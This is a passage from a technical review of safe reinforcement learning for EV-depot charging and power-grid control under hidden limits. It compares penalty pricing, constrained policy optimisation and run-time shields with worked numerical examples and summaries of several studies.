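The previous method assigns each step a cost and adds up the costs. This works poorly for a limit on a four-hour average, because 120 kW may be acceptable after a quiet afternoon and forbidden after two busy hours. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, learn such limits from sequences labelled safe or unsafe. "Non-Markovian" means that the present state alone is not enough to judge compliance.

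Their model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary h of what it has read. At each step it estimates the probability that the step is safe, given the state s, the action a and the summary. The probability that the whole sequence is safe is the product of these estimates, or in logarithms:

log P(safe) = Σₜ log P(step t is safe | sₜ, hₜ, aₜ)

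One bad step gives the whole sequence a low score. If the network gives four hours of charging probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.02, the product is about 0.02. The sum also spreads one label for a whole night over its individual hours, so the controller gets a signal at each decision. In Low and Kumar's algorithm, the policy also receives the summary, so it can slow down when the recent average is already high.

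The main experiments included three simulated robots with limits on their average speed over a window of time. Low and Kumar recorded about 400,000 runs per task while an ordinary learning algorithm trained without constraints, and a script labelled each run. The network's labels were 97% to 99% accurate. Low and Kumar report that the policy learned to keep at least the required 90% of its runs within the limit while still earning good rewards. They also report that it did better on several tasks than a version whose policy did not receive the summary.

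A depot could not collect this training set on a live network, because the set must include many examples of broken limits. A simulator could supply them safely, but somebody would have to label the runs. Anyone who writes a script to do this has to know the rule, and the designer could then give that rule to the controller directly. The method is more useful if the operator labels the simulated nights itself and keeps its calculation private, though 400,000 nights would be far too many for a person to review.

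### Too loose or too tight

A learned limit that is too loose leads to violations, and one that is too tight wastes capacity. The earlier example valued energy at €0.30 per kWh and set a penalty of €0.40 per kWh of overload. A limit that is 10 kW too tight for an hour therefore costs the depot €3 in undelivered energy, while one that is 10 kW too loose earns it €3 and incurs a €4 penalty, a net loss of €1. A designer who tuned the method for the best total score would lean towards limits that are too loose. That would be reasonable if the penalty covered all the harm from breaching an imposed limit, but it seldom does, because a single breach may damage equipment or get the depot disconnected.

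A limit that is too loose is also more likely to be noticed than one that is too tight, because the controller will eventually draw too much power, and a penalty or a complaint may follow. If the limit is too tight, the controller never draws enough power to reveal the error. Zuo and He's optimistic estimate avoids this problem by encouraging the controller to try actions that may exceed the limit. A depot would need the operator's permission for such trials, so it could ask the operator for the limit instead.

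A measure of how uncertain the learned limit is helps a designer choose between these errors more sensibly. Of the four methods, only Zuo and He's gives a margin of error for the limit itself. Low and Kumar's network and Li and colleagues' model both give a probability that a run is safe. A value near one half could mean that the run is close to the limit, or that the training data contained few runs like it. For limits of known form, Zhang and colleagues derive how far a small error in the model of the machine's movements would shift the result, but their neural network gives only a score. They leave uncertainty about rewards and movements to future work. Inverse methods published in 2024 by Xu and Liu and by Subramanian and colleagues account for uncertainty, but Zhang and colleagues note that these methods still need to collect new data by acting.

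For the second depot, with its full vans, the records are consistent with any limit of 60 kW or more. Zhang and colleagues' network would probably place the limit close to 60 kW, because its training pulls the scores of the expert's states towards zero. That is cautious, but the score alone would not show whether the records had established that limit or merely allowed it.

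## Does putting a price on violations during training work?

Whether somebody supplied the limit or a program inferred it, the controller still needs an incentive to respect it. The usual method is to put a price on violations during training, like the €0.40 per kWh of overload in the earlier example. The designer can set a fixed price or let the training algorithm adjust it.

### A price that never changes

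A fixed penalty can fail when breaking the limit is most valuable. Suppose an extra kWh of charging at the depot is worth €0.10 in most hours and €0.60 in the evening, just before a late delivery round. The designer sets a fixed penalty of €0.30 for each kWh above the transformer's limit. In most hours the controller would lose €0.20 on each excess kWh, so it stays within the limit. In the evening it gains €0.30 on each excess kWh, so it overloads the transformer as far as the vans' batteries allow.

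A penalty above €0.60 would stop the evening overload too, but the designer would have to know that threshold in advance and recheck it whenever the delivery schedule changed. A fixed penalty is also a poor way to meet an average limit. Suppose the operator tolerates an average of 10 kWh of overload a day and the vans could use 30 kWh every evening. Any penalty below €0.60 then produces 30 kWh of overload, and any penalty above it produces none. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties throughout deep learning, reports a similar result for a constraint with a target of 70%. Every penalty tested either violated the constraint or overshot the target and lost accuracy.

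### A price that adjusts itself

The alternative is to raise the price when violations exceed the budget and lower it when they fall short:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − budget))

Here λ is the price and η is a step size. Suppose λ is €0.20 per kWh and the policy averages 30 kWh of overload a day over a batch of simulated days, which is 20 kWh above the budget of 10 kWh. With η = 0.01, the price rises by 0.01 × 20 = €0.20, to €0.40 per kWh, and training continues at the new price.

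What happens next depends on how much each kWh of overload is worth. Suppose that 10 of the 30 kWh are worth €0.60 each, 10 are worth €0.45 and 10 are worth €0.30. At a price of €0.40, the controller gives up the 10 kWh worth €0.30, so the overload falls to 20 kWh and the price rises to €0.50. At €0.50, the controller keeps only the 10 kWh worth €0.60. The overload now equals the budget, so the update leaves the price unchanged. If the overload had dropped below 10 kWh, the price would have fallen until the controller used the rest of the budget or the price reached zero.

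The controller gives up any overload worth less than the price, so the remaining 10 kWh are the ones worth €0.60, and they fall in the most expensive hours. This may be bad for the operator, since the depot's evening rush could coincide with the households' peak. The update uses only the average, so it cannot favour overloads at times when the network has room.

This procedure is called Lagrangian training, after the expression it works on:

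min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { E[Σₜ rₜ] − λ · (E[Σₜ cₜ] − d) }

Training adjusts the policy π to increase the expression and the price λ to decrease it, so λ rises whenever the expected cost exceeds the budget d. *Position* points out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

### Why the price can swing

Now suppose that all 30 kWh are worth €0.60 each, as in the fixed-penalty example. The price rises from €0.20 to €0.40 and then to €0.60. At €0.60 the controller gains nothing by overloading, and we assume it holds back. The measured overload is then zero, so the price falls to €0.50. At that price, overloading by all 30 kWh is profitable again, and the price rises to €0.70. Two batches without overload bring it back to €0.50, and the cycle repeats.

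Over each cycle the overload averages exactly 10 kWh a day, but no policy in the cycle produces that amount. The depot gets a policy that overloads by 30 kWh a day or one that never overloads, depending on when training stops. The earlier guarantee for controllers with hidden information has the same limitation because it bounds an average over policies, not the last policy.

Neural networks change more gradually than this, but *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that oscillation near the budget is common and training is sensitive to the relative step sizes of the policy and the price. It credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel with using control engineering to explain the oscillation. The price is a running sum of past violations, so it can still be too high after the violations have stopped. They added a term proportional to the latest violation, which damps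 the swings, and another that follows the trend in the cost. The drawback, according to *CSPO* (2026), is that the designer has more settings to tune.

Another variation sets a separate price for each state, so that an overload during the households' peak could carry a higher price than one at midday. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to set these prices. The paper warns that such a network can make the oscillation worse, partly because it may wrongly penalise safe states close to dangerous ones. Its remedy includes an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

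### Self-tuning prices at two charging sites

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested self-adjusting penalties for violations on the 42 kW transformer described earlier and on a simulated Dutch district with 600 charging ports and 122 substations. The reward measures how closely a site follows a power profile that its operator bought the day before. One penalty applies to transformer overload and another to vehicles that leave without enough charge.

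The overload price has two parts. If v is the average daily overload in the latest batch of training days, the algorithm updates a running sum S and then the price:

S ← S + 2v,  λ = S + 5v

Suppose S starts at 10 and the first batch averages 3 kWh of overload a day. S rises to 16 and the price to 31. If the next batch has no overload, S stays at 16 and the price drops back to 16. The term 5v makes the price respond strongly to a new violation without leaving it at that level afterwards. (The price is in units of a rescaled reward, so it does not translate into euros.)

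The budget for overload is zero, so v is never negative and S never falls. If some overload is unavoidable, the price rises until it reaches a cap set by the designer. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues saw this when they let the policy change the existing dispatcher's commands only slightly. They interpret such a rise as a sign that the target cannot be met. To keep the target achievable in the main runs, they gave the policy full control of the charging power and penalized it only for overload that less charging could have prevented.

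Training also used a limit 5% below the real one and a service target of 0.98, above the 0.95 the site required. Service is the average charge at departure as a share of the charge expected. The comparison covered 100 days, with five training runs for each learned controller.

| Controller | District: overload (kWh/day) | District: service | Single transformer: overload (kWh/day) | Single transformer: service |
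|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power on arrival | 3.98 | 0.997 | 5.23 | 0.998 |
| Round-Robin, the existing dispatcher | 3.59 | 0.959 | 1.86 | 0.974 |
| DDPG, reward only | 1.33 | 0.823 | 5.58 | 0.995 |
| PPO, reward only | 0.98 | 0.845 | 0.31 | 0.873 |
| CPO, constrained updates | 0.0041 | 0.686 | 0 | 0.691 |
| Fixed prices | 0.0019 | 0.988 | 0.0004 | 0.975 |
| Self-tuning prices | 0.0017 | 0.989 | 0.0014 | 0.985 |
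| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.994 |

Round-Robin charges the vehicles in turn and ignores the transformer limit. Compared with Round-Robin, self-tuning prices cut the share of days with any overload from 77% to 0.4% in the district and from 49% to 0.6% on the single transformer. The worst overload on the single transformer fell from 19.3 kW to 1.6 kW. The site followed its purchased profile 27% more closely in the district but 22% less closely on the single transformer, where the limit left less room.

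These results support pricing violations, but they are weaker evidence for adjusting the price automatically. In the district, the hand-set prices did as well as the self-tuning version. On the single transformer they gave slightly worse service, but in shorter runs another fixed pair served vehicles better than the self-tuning version, with no clear difference in overload. Finding that pair took a search, and some fixed prices worked badly. One pair with a low overload price and a high service price overloaded the transformer on 27% of days. Raising the fixed overload price from 100 to 2,000 reduced the energy delivered from about 110 to 92 kWh a day, although overload was already close to zero. The self-tuning version used the same settings at both sites.

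During training, overload in the district came close to zero but was rarely exactly zero. Training was also unsafe, because the learner overloaded the single transformer more than Round-Robin did in the first batch of days. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues therefore say that training should be done in simulation. All their results also come from simulation.

### Solving for compliance at every update

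The CPO row in the table is constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017. CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. It does this instead of adjusting a price between updates.

Suppose the depot's policy has one adjustable number, its evening charging power. The policy averages 12 kWh of overload against a budget of 10 kWh, and each 1 kW cut in power would remove 2 kWh of overload. CPO has to cut at least 1 kW, and it cuts no more than that because charging earns reward. It also caps the size of each change, because its estimates hold only near the current policy. If the cap were 0.5 kW, no permitted change would meet the budget. CPO would then take a recovery step, which cuts the full 0.5 kW to reduce the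 overload and ignores the reward.

In the district, every CPO update was a recovery step, so none optimized the policy's reward. This explains why the policy nearly avoided overload but barely charged any vehicles. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to their set-up, which gave CPO an overload budget of zero and no term for service.

CPO did much better in a comparison that used positive budgets. Zhang, Rigo-Mariani and colleagues tested six algorithms in *Safe On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Electric Vehicle Charging Management*, on a charging station whose controller does not know when vehicles will leave or how much energy they need. The transformer may carry at most 1.5 times its rating, its oil may not exceed 105 °C, and its hottest point may not exceed 120 °C. The controller reads these temperatures, but not two internal quantities that determine how the hottest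 point heats up. The oil warms slowly, with a time constant of three hours, so a heavy load in the afternoon leaves less capacity for the evening.

The controllers were trained on data from January to June 2019 and tested on August, October and December. A daily score measured how far a controller's reward and cost together were from those of a schedule calculated with full information, with 0 meaning no difference. In August, with 22 kW chargers, CPO scored 0.11 and projection-based CPO, a similar method, scored 0.07. Two Lagrangian methods scored 0.17 and 0.31, and two methods with penalty functions scored 0.16 and 0.24. With 50 kW chargers, the CPO methods scored about 0.2 and the others between 0.29 and 0.36.

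The score combines reward and cost, so it does not show which method broke the limits least. The Lagrangian methods also updated the price without the term for the latest violation. Projection-based CPO reduced violations by 90.5% to 96.6% compared with charging every vehicle immediately. Zhang, Rigo-Mariani and colleagues explain that the training method only keeps violations within a tolerance, and they leave eliminating the rest to future work.

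### Raising the price before the budget runs out

A price that responds to measured violations necessarily responds late. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, make the price depend on how much of the budget is left. If the policy's expected cost is g above the budget (so g is negative while it complies), the effective price is:

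λ = −1 / (τg) when g ≤ −1/τ², and λ = τ otherwise

If the designer sets τ = 1 at the depot, the price is €0.10 per kWh when the policy is 10 kWh below its budget, €0.50 when it is 2 kWh below, and €1 when it is 1 kWh below or over the budget. If another kWh of overload is always worth €0.60, training brings the policy to about 1.7 kWh below the budget, where the price is also €0.60. The method creates a safety margin, but the margin shrinks as energy becomes more valuable. If a kWh were worth more than €1, exceeding the budget would be profitable again.

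In tests on four simulated robots with speed limits, the method kept average cost within the budget on all four, while a Lagrangian method exceeded it on three. Yang and colleagues' complaint about delay is more convincing than their claim that an ordinary multiplier applies no penalty while the policy complies. That claim is not true of every multiplier, since the depot's price stayed at €0.50 after the overload had come within budget.

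The boundary in this method is the budget for average cost, so a policy can stay well within it even when a particular evening is heading for an overload. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, address this with an algorithm that learns how soon the current policy will cause a violation. In the simplest case, a violation N steps ahead gives a risk of γ^N, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the risk is 0.12 at 20 steps and 0.59 at five. When the change that would raise the reward conflicts with the one that would lower this risk, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each before combining them.

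They tested the method on a car that must stop before an obstacle. It stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time from every position, but its cost was 39% above the optimum, and a Lagrangian method failed from at least one position. The car's speed and distance were fully observable, whereas a depot controller that could not observe the depot's limit would have to estimate the risk of violating it from the observations it had.

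### Where does the cost signal come from?

All these methods need to measure violations during training, but the finished policy does not need that measurement and may never see the limit. Hiding the limit from the policy makes the necessary price much higher. Suppose the limit is 70 kW on one evening in ten and 100 kW otherwise, and the controller has no signal telling it which applies. Each kWh above 70 kW earns €0.60 every evening but incurs the penalty on only one evening in ten, so the price must exceed €6 to keep the load at 70 kW. If the controller could see the limit, any price above €0.60 would be enough. A self-adjusting price with a budget of zero would rise until it was high enough, but only if the simulator used the true limit. If the simulator used 100 kW every evening, it would register no overload and the price would never rise, while the real transformer would carry 30 kW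 too much on one evening in ten.

The designer may have only a monthly bill. If it lists 900 kWh of excess over 30 days, the average is 30 kWh a day, and the price rises from €0.20 to €0.40 as before. The total is enough to update the price, but to improve the policy, the algorithm also has to work out which charging decisions caused the excess.

A controller can learn from delayed totals if it receives enough of them. In the charging study, the service cost arrives as one figure at the end of each simulated day, and training ran for a million steps, or about 10,400 days. Even so, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues added a temporary penalty at each vehicle's departure, and they did not test whether training works without it. With monthly bills, a million quarter-hour steps would take almost 29 years and produce about 350 figures. A simulator could produce the bills faster, but a designer who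 can simulate the bill knows the rule behind it and can calculate each step's cost directly. Hao and colleagues also note that feedback becomes sparse as violations become rare, and a month without a penalty would not show the depot how close it came to one.

### When the limit changes after training

The price on violations normally stops adjusting when training ends. In the charging study, it also isn't an input to the policy, so a rise in overload after installation doesn't change the controller's behaviour. The policy can still follow a lower limit if it receives the new limit as an input and was trained on similar ones.

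The closest evidence on unannounced changes comes from tests in which Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues gave the trained policy wrong information about the single transformer. When the policy's figure for the limit was 5% too high, an error equal to the margin used in training, overload occurred on 1.2% of days, and the worst excess in each run was just under 1 kW when averaged across the five training runs. When its figure for the other customers' load was 20% too low, overload occurred on 4.4% of days. At the depot, an unannounced cut from 100 to 70 kW would leave the controller with a figure 43% too high, a much larger error than any in these tests.

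Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues advise against using their method without retraining when a site's layout or load changes. Training took about 16 hours on average for the single transformer. That is quick enough for a permanent change that the operator announces in advance, but not for a new kind of restriction that starts the same evening.

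## Can a filter at run time enforce a partly hidden limit?

A shield checks each action just before the controller takes it, and blocks or changes any action that would break a limit. The limit is a numerical input to this check, so if a depot is told at six o'clock of a 70 kW restriction, the shield can enforce it at once, without retraining the controller. But the shield needs both the limit's value and a model that predicts what each action will do.

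### Checking one step ahead

Suppose the depot's neighbours draw 30 kW, the limit is 70 kW, and the policy proposes 60 kW for the vans. The shield predicts a total of 90 kW, so it charges the vans at 40 kW instead.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, uses this procedure on simulated transmission grids. Prediction is harder there, because disconnecting one line pushes its power onto others. The policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line. The shield then simulates the next step and calculates the load on every line as a share of that line's capacity. It rejects action a in state s if:

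max over lines ℓ of ρ_ℓ(f(s, a)) > ρ_max

Here f is the simulator, ρ_ℓ is the predicted loading of line ℓ, and ρ_max is a threshold at or just below 1. The simulator starts from the complete state of the grid, so nothing is hidden from the shield.

Malik trained the policies on a small grid and then tested them after forced line outages. An ordinary policy survived an average of 50 of 200 steps, and its most heavily loaded line peaked at 121% of capacity. With a shield, the same kind of policy survived 158 steps, but the peak was still 114%. A two-level controller did best. Its policy proposes goals for how the grid should be connected, and a lower layer carries them out. With a shield, it survived all 200 steps with a peak of 85%. The shield had little to correct, intervening only once in every four runs, compared with about 24 times per run for the ordinary policy.

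Malik also moved the controllers to a much larger grid without retraining them. The two-level controller with a shield again survived all 200 steps, with a peak of 87%. The ordinary policy without a shield did almost as well, surviving 200 steps with a peak of 88%. This is evidence that the policies transferred to the new grid, but it doesn't show that they needed a shield there.

A shield that rejects every predicted overload should not allow a peak of 114%. The fallback may explain the peak. According to the appendix, the shield replaces a rejected action with doing nothing, which can also leave a line overloaded after an outage. The main text instead describes falling back to the nearest safe action, and it gives a different threshold. The preprint still contains an instruction to replace placeholder charts, so its figures are provisional at best.

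### Keeping a way back

Even with a perfect simulator, an action can pass a one-step check and leave no safe action afterwards. Suppose the depot's chargers can cut their combined power by at most 20 kW per quarter-hour, and the limit can fall from 100 to 70 kW from one quarter-hour to the next. A load of 100 kW is safe now, but if the limit then falls, the depot can only get down to 80 kW and will break the limit. To prevent this, the shield has to keep the load at or below 90 kW while the limit is still 100 kW.

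*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar delay in a village power system with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. A generator that stops must cool down for five minutes and then warm up for three, so stopping it can be safe now but cause a shortage several minutes later.

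Their design gives each group of constraints its own shield. The battery's shield normally keeps the charge between 10% and 90%. Each generator's shield enforces rules such as a minimum running time of 30 minutes and a 48-hour average of at most 70% of its rated power. Another shield makes the two generators start in a fixed order and share the load equally. The top shield keeps supply equal to demand, and it simulates the shields below it so that it does not rely on power they would block.

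Before accepting a command to start or stop a generator, the top shield simulates the next nine minutes. It assumes that demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record, towards their recorded extremes, while the battery discharges at full power. If the village would run short of power even if the controller kept ordering generators to start, the shield replaces the command. A second simulation, with steady demand and wind, checks whether the system could meet demand without its emergency reserves.

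On 100 simulated test days, the learned controller used 24% less fuel than a rule currently used in industry, with similar battery wear and no violations. Each step, including the look-ahead simulations, took less than 0.05 seconds. Without the look-ahead shield, a controller trained with a penalty for shortages still sometimes ran short. A Lagrangian controller, which automatically adjusted its penalty for violations, avoided shortages but used more fuel than the shielded one.

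The shield in these tests knew the exact state of every device. Its only unknowns were future demand, wind and battery commands, and it handled them by planning for the worst case. The guarantee would fail if demand rose faster than it ever had in the records.

### Moving to the nearest safe action

Many shields replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, a method called action projection. If u is the proposed action and x the state, the controller carries out:

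Φ(x, u) = the safe action ũ that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖²

Suppose the limit leaves 50 kW for two groups of vans, and the policy requests 40 kW for the first and 30 kW for the second. The projection takes 10 kW from each, which gives 30 and 20 kW. A request for 45 and 35 kW would produce the same result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this "action aliasing" and examines how it affects training.

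A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the filter changes the learner's request without showing it the change. Different requests that the filter turns into the same action then earn the same reward, so the reward does not teach the learner to make requests that need less correction. Alternatively, the designer can make the projection the last stage of the policy, so that the learner calculates how a change in the request would alter the final action. At the depot, raising both requests by 1 kW would not alter the final action, so this calculation also gives the learner no guidance on whether to raise or lower them together.

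Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same under both treatments. For some algorithms with randomised policies, even the training updates are identical. With deterministic policies the treatments can produce different results, and in their experiments aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy.

A common remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the requested and final actions. The request for 40 and 30 kW then incurs a penalty proportional to 10² + 10² = 200, and the request for 45 and 35 kW one proportional to 15² + 15² = 450, so the learner can tell them apart. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable remedies, projection inside the policy could match or outperform projection in the environment. Penalties can also worsen performance. In the village power system, Nekoei and colleagues got their best results without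 penalising interventions, because penalised controllers kept the generators on longer to avoid triggering the shield.

The depot would comply equally well under either treatment, because only the projected action reaches the chargers. However, a policy trained behind a filter may keep requesting too much power, so removing the filter after training would be unsafe. The calculation also needs the set of safe actions, which at the depot depends on the limit.

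### Allowing only what is safe under every possible limit

The shield that held the transformer to 70 kW in an earlier example uses the belief support, which is the set of hidden states that the observations have not ruled out. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in that set. If the possible limits are 70, 85 and 100 kW and a signal rules out the lowest, the permitted load rises from 70 to 85 kW.

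Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, update the support B after an action a and an observation o as follows, in the notation of the earlier belief update:

B′ = { s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′) > 0 }

The first condition collects every state that could come next, and the second removes those in which the observation could not have occurred. Suppose the operator confirms a limit of 100 kW at six o'clock and then the link fails. If the operator can lower the limit by one level every quarter-hour, the support is {85, 100} at a quarter past six and {70, 85, 100} at half past. The permitted load therefore falls from 100 to 85 to 70 kW until a new message arrives. The voltmeter cannot stop this decline, because neither of its readings rules out any limit.

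The update depends only on which changes are possible, not on how likely they are, so the designer does not need to estimate how often the operator lowers the limit. The drawback is that a 70 kW limit that applies one evening in a thousand restricts charging as much as one that applies every other evening.

Carr and colleagues' shield prevents dead ends by allowing an action only if, whatever happens next, some policy could still avoid every unsafe state. Computing this in advance means considering sets of states, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Three possible limits give seven non-empty sets, but combining them with 20 possible levels of neighbours' load gives 60 states and about 10¹⁸ sets.

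### Building the shield in parts

Carr and colleagues reduce the computation by dividing the model into smaller ones. In one task, an agent must escape an 8 × 8 grid with traps and can tell only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on an ordinary square. They split the grid into quarters and compute a shield for each, including the squares just outside that the agent could reach in one move. If the agent may be in either of two quarters, it can take only the actions that both shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove that the combined shield keeps the agent out of every unsafe state, provided the parts cover every state and every possible starting point. A depot could similarly use one shield to track the limit and another to track the vans' batteries.

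The table shows how long it took to compute the shields for the trap grid and two other tasks. In "Evade", the agent has to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, and in "Intercept", it has to catch a robot before the robot leaves the grid. Carr and colleagues stopped any calculation that exceeded 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task and width of grid | One shield for the whole model | Shields for the parts |
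|---|---|---|
| Traps, 10 squares | 598 s | 55 s |
| Traps, 20 squares | Stopped | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 squares | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade, 16 squares | Stopped | 9,601 s |
| Intercept, 10 squares | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 squares | Stopped | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles models two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods did, but the sizes they report show a smaller gain. The largest model they solved with a single shield had 10,368 states. The largest model of known size that they solved in parts had 49,235, nearly five times as many. They give no size for the 16-square version of Evade.

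Agents with either kind of shield committed no violations, while agents without one averaged 3,153 during training and 1,023 afterwards. The shields also helped the agents finish their tasks. During training, 90% of runs succeeded with the single shield, 75% with the shields built in parts and 25% with no shield. After training, 95% succeeded with either kind of shield and 40% without one.

### Ignoring unlikely states

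If an operator accepts a small risk of violation, the filter can be less cautious. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026), the filter uses the full belief, including its probabilities. It changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe state below a chosen level δ.

That probability covers a whole period, whereas earlier filters of this kind limited the risk only at each moment. If a depot accepted an independent 1% risk of overload in each of a day's 96 quarter-hours, its risk of at least one overload that day would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%.

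Vahs and colleagues represent the belief by thousands of particles, each of which is one guess at the true state. The filter moves every particle forward according to the model. When a measurement arrives, it keeps more copies of the particles that fit the measurement and fewer of the others. To get from particles to a guarantee, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a set of samples into a bound with a known chance of being right. If a new value and k samples are independent draws from the same distribution, the new value is at most the r-th smallest sample with probability at least 1 − δ, where:

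r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the depot's controller has 99 samples of the neighbours' load and accepts a 5% risk for the next quarter-hour. It uses the 95th smallest sample as its bound on the load. If that is 42 kW and the limit is known to be 100 kW, the vans may draw 58 kW. A shield that allowed for every possible load up to 45 kW would let them draw only 55 kW. With fewer than 19 samples, the method could not give a bound at the 5% level.

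Sometimes no action is safe enough until the controller knows more. Vahs and colleagues therefore add a separate module that seeks information. They report better safety and task success than existing planning programs, and their system chose actions in real time. In their hardware tests, a robot that did not know its starting position located itself by detecting when it bumped into walls. The depot cannot safely test its limit this way, but it can check a meter more often.

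The guarantee assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A wrong model causes a separate error that adding particles cannot fix. If the depot's model understates how much the bakery's load varies, the particles will cluster too closely, and the real risk may be well above 5%.

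### Learning the model while running

A controller can correct some errors in its model from experience. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, study simulated robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties change from one run to the next without being announced. Their shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

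ŝₜ₊₁ = b₁g₁(sₜ, aₜ) + … + bₖgₖ(sₜ, aₜ)

The functions g stay fixed, and the controller keeps adjusting the weights b to fit the movements it has just observed. At the depot, a simple version could learn what fraction of the requested power the vans accept. If requests for 10, 20 and 30 kW added 4, 9 and 11 kW to the load, the best-fitting single weight is 550/1,400, or about 0.39. The shield would then predict that a 50 kW request adds just under 20 kW.

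The shield first checks whether the robot is too far from every obstacle to collide in one step. If so, the policy acts freely. Otherwise, the shield takes several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors. It chooses among the highest-scoring actions that remain safe. If none remains safe, it takes the highest-scoring one anyway.

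Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most:

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

In the bound, δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for steps where no safe action is available. Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2%, so the bound is also 2% if a safe action is always available. If ε̄ is 0.1, the bound rises to 11.8%. The theorem does not give the value of ε̄, and Kwon and colleagues note that guaranteeing a value of zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. The shield also has no margin during the first 100 steps of each run, when the controller has the least information, because it calculates the margin from the errors collected in those steps.

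The experiments compare the adaptive shield with six competing algorithms that were given the true physical properties as inputs. The shield had to infer these properties. Comparisons with such oracle baselines help to show how much of a controller's poor performance comes from missing information. If a controller does badly even with the true values, better inference will not help it much.

The tests covered two robots and four tasks, with extra obstacles and physical properties outside the training range. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from costly actions. They report that this combination consistently offered a good balance between high reward and few violations. Two of the oracle baselines, CPO and Saute, also kept violations low but earned less reward. The others varied widely. The method reportedly reduces violations but is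 not guaranteed to eliminate them.

This comparison does not show that inferring the hidden values is as good as knowing them, because the competing algorithms also lacked the adaptive shield. A cleaner test would run the same shielded controller with and without the true values. Kwon and colleagues did compare the predictions alone, and found that their model predicted about as accurately as one given the true values.

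The full method lengthened each run by 5% to 45%, depending on the robot and task. For example, the car-like robot's run time rose from 3.94 to 5.05 seconds on the goal-reaching task and from 4.72 to 6.54 seconds on the object-pushing task. The shield needed its full check on 7% to 29% of steps.

The method learns how actions change the world, but the operator's limit does not affect those changes. The depot could use the method to predict its load more accurately, but would still need to get the limit from another source.

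### When the list of possible limits is wrong

The belief-support shield protects the transformer only from limits that the designer has listed. Suppose the list contains 70, 85 and 100 kW, and the operator sets an emergency limit of 60 kW. The shield still allows 70 kW, which is a 10 kW overload in every quarter-hour. If the operator sends the new figure, the update leaves the support empty because no state on the list could have produced that message. The designer can program the controller to stop charging when this happens, but the controller gets no such warning if the operator doesn't announce the cut.

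Carr and colleagues explain that the guarantee requires the model to contain every transition that can occur. Including transitions that never occur does not make the shield unsafe, but may make it more restrictive. The designer can therefore add a 60 kW limit to the list, though the shield will then allow 10 kW less charging whenever the observations do not rule that limit out. But if the list includes a 25 kW limit and the neighbours draw 30 kW, that limit would be exceeded even with every van unplugged. No action is then safe in every possible state, so no shield can provide the guarantee.

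A requirement to finish charging can cause the same difficulty. If the neighbours are drawing 30 kW and the limit could still be 70 kW, the shield leaves 40 kW for the vans, or 320 kWh over eight hours. If the vans need 400 kWh by six in the morning, no policy can guarantee both the charge and the limit. Carr and colleagues' shields can also require an agent to reach a goal eventually, but they put no bound on how long that takes, so they can't guarantee that a van is charged by its departure time. The depot would have to send some vans out partly charged, accept a risk of overload, or get better information from the operator.

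A guaranteed minimum from the operator, such as the 4.2 kW in the German rules, would help with both problems. The designer would know the lowest possible limit, and the controller would always have at least one permitted action.

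## What happens when a grid operator sets the limit by a private calculation?

A shield needs a list of possible limits, but an operator may calculate a new limit every quarter-hour from private network data. The customer can then find out how much power it can have only by requesting some. PJM's "connect and manage" option for large loads points towards this kind of arrangement. Lu and Xu modelled such an arrangement in May 2026, using a simulated data centre that can draw 1,268 MW, more than 12,000 times the depot's normal limit.

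### One round of the protocol

Every 15 minutes the data centre requests an amount of power. The operator replies with the amount it accepts, and the data centre divides that amount among its processors and battery. If the network has room, the operator accepts the whole request. Otherwise it makes the smallest cut that keeps the network secure:

accepted power = requested power − cut

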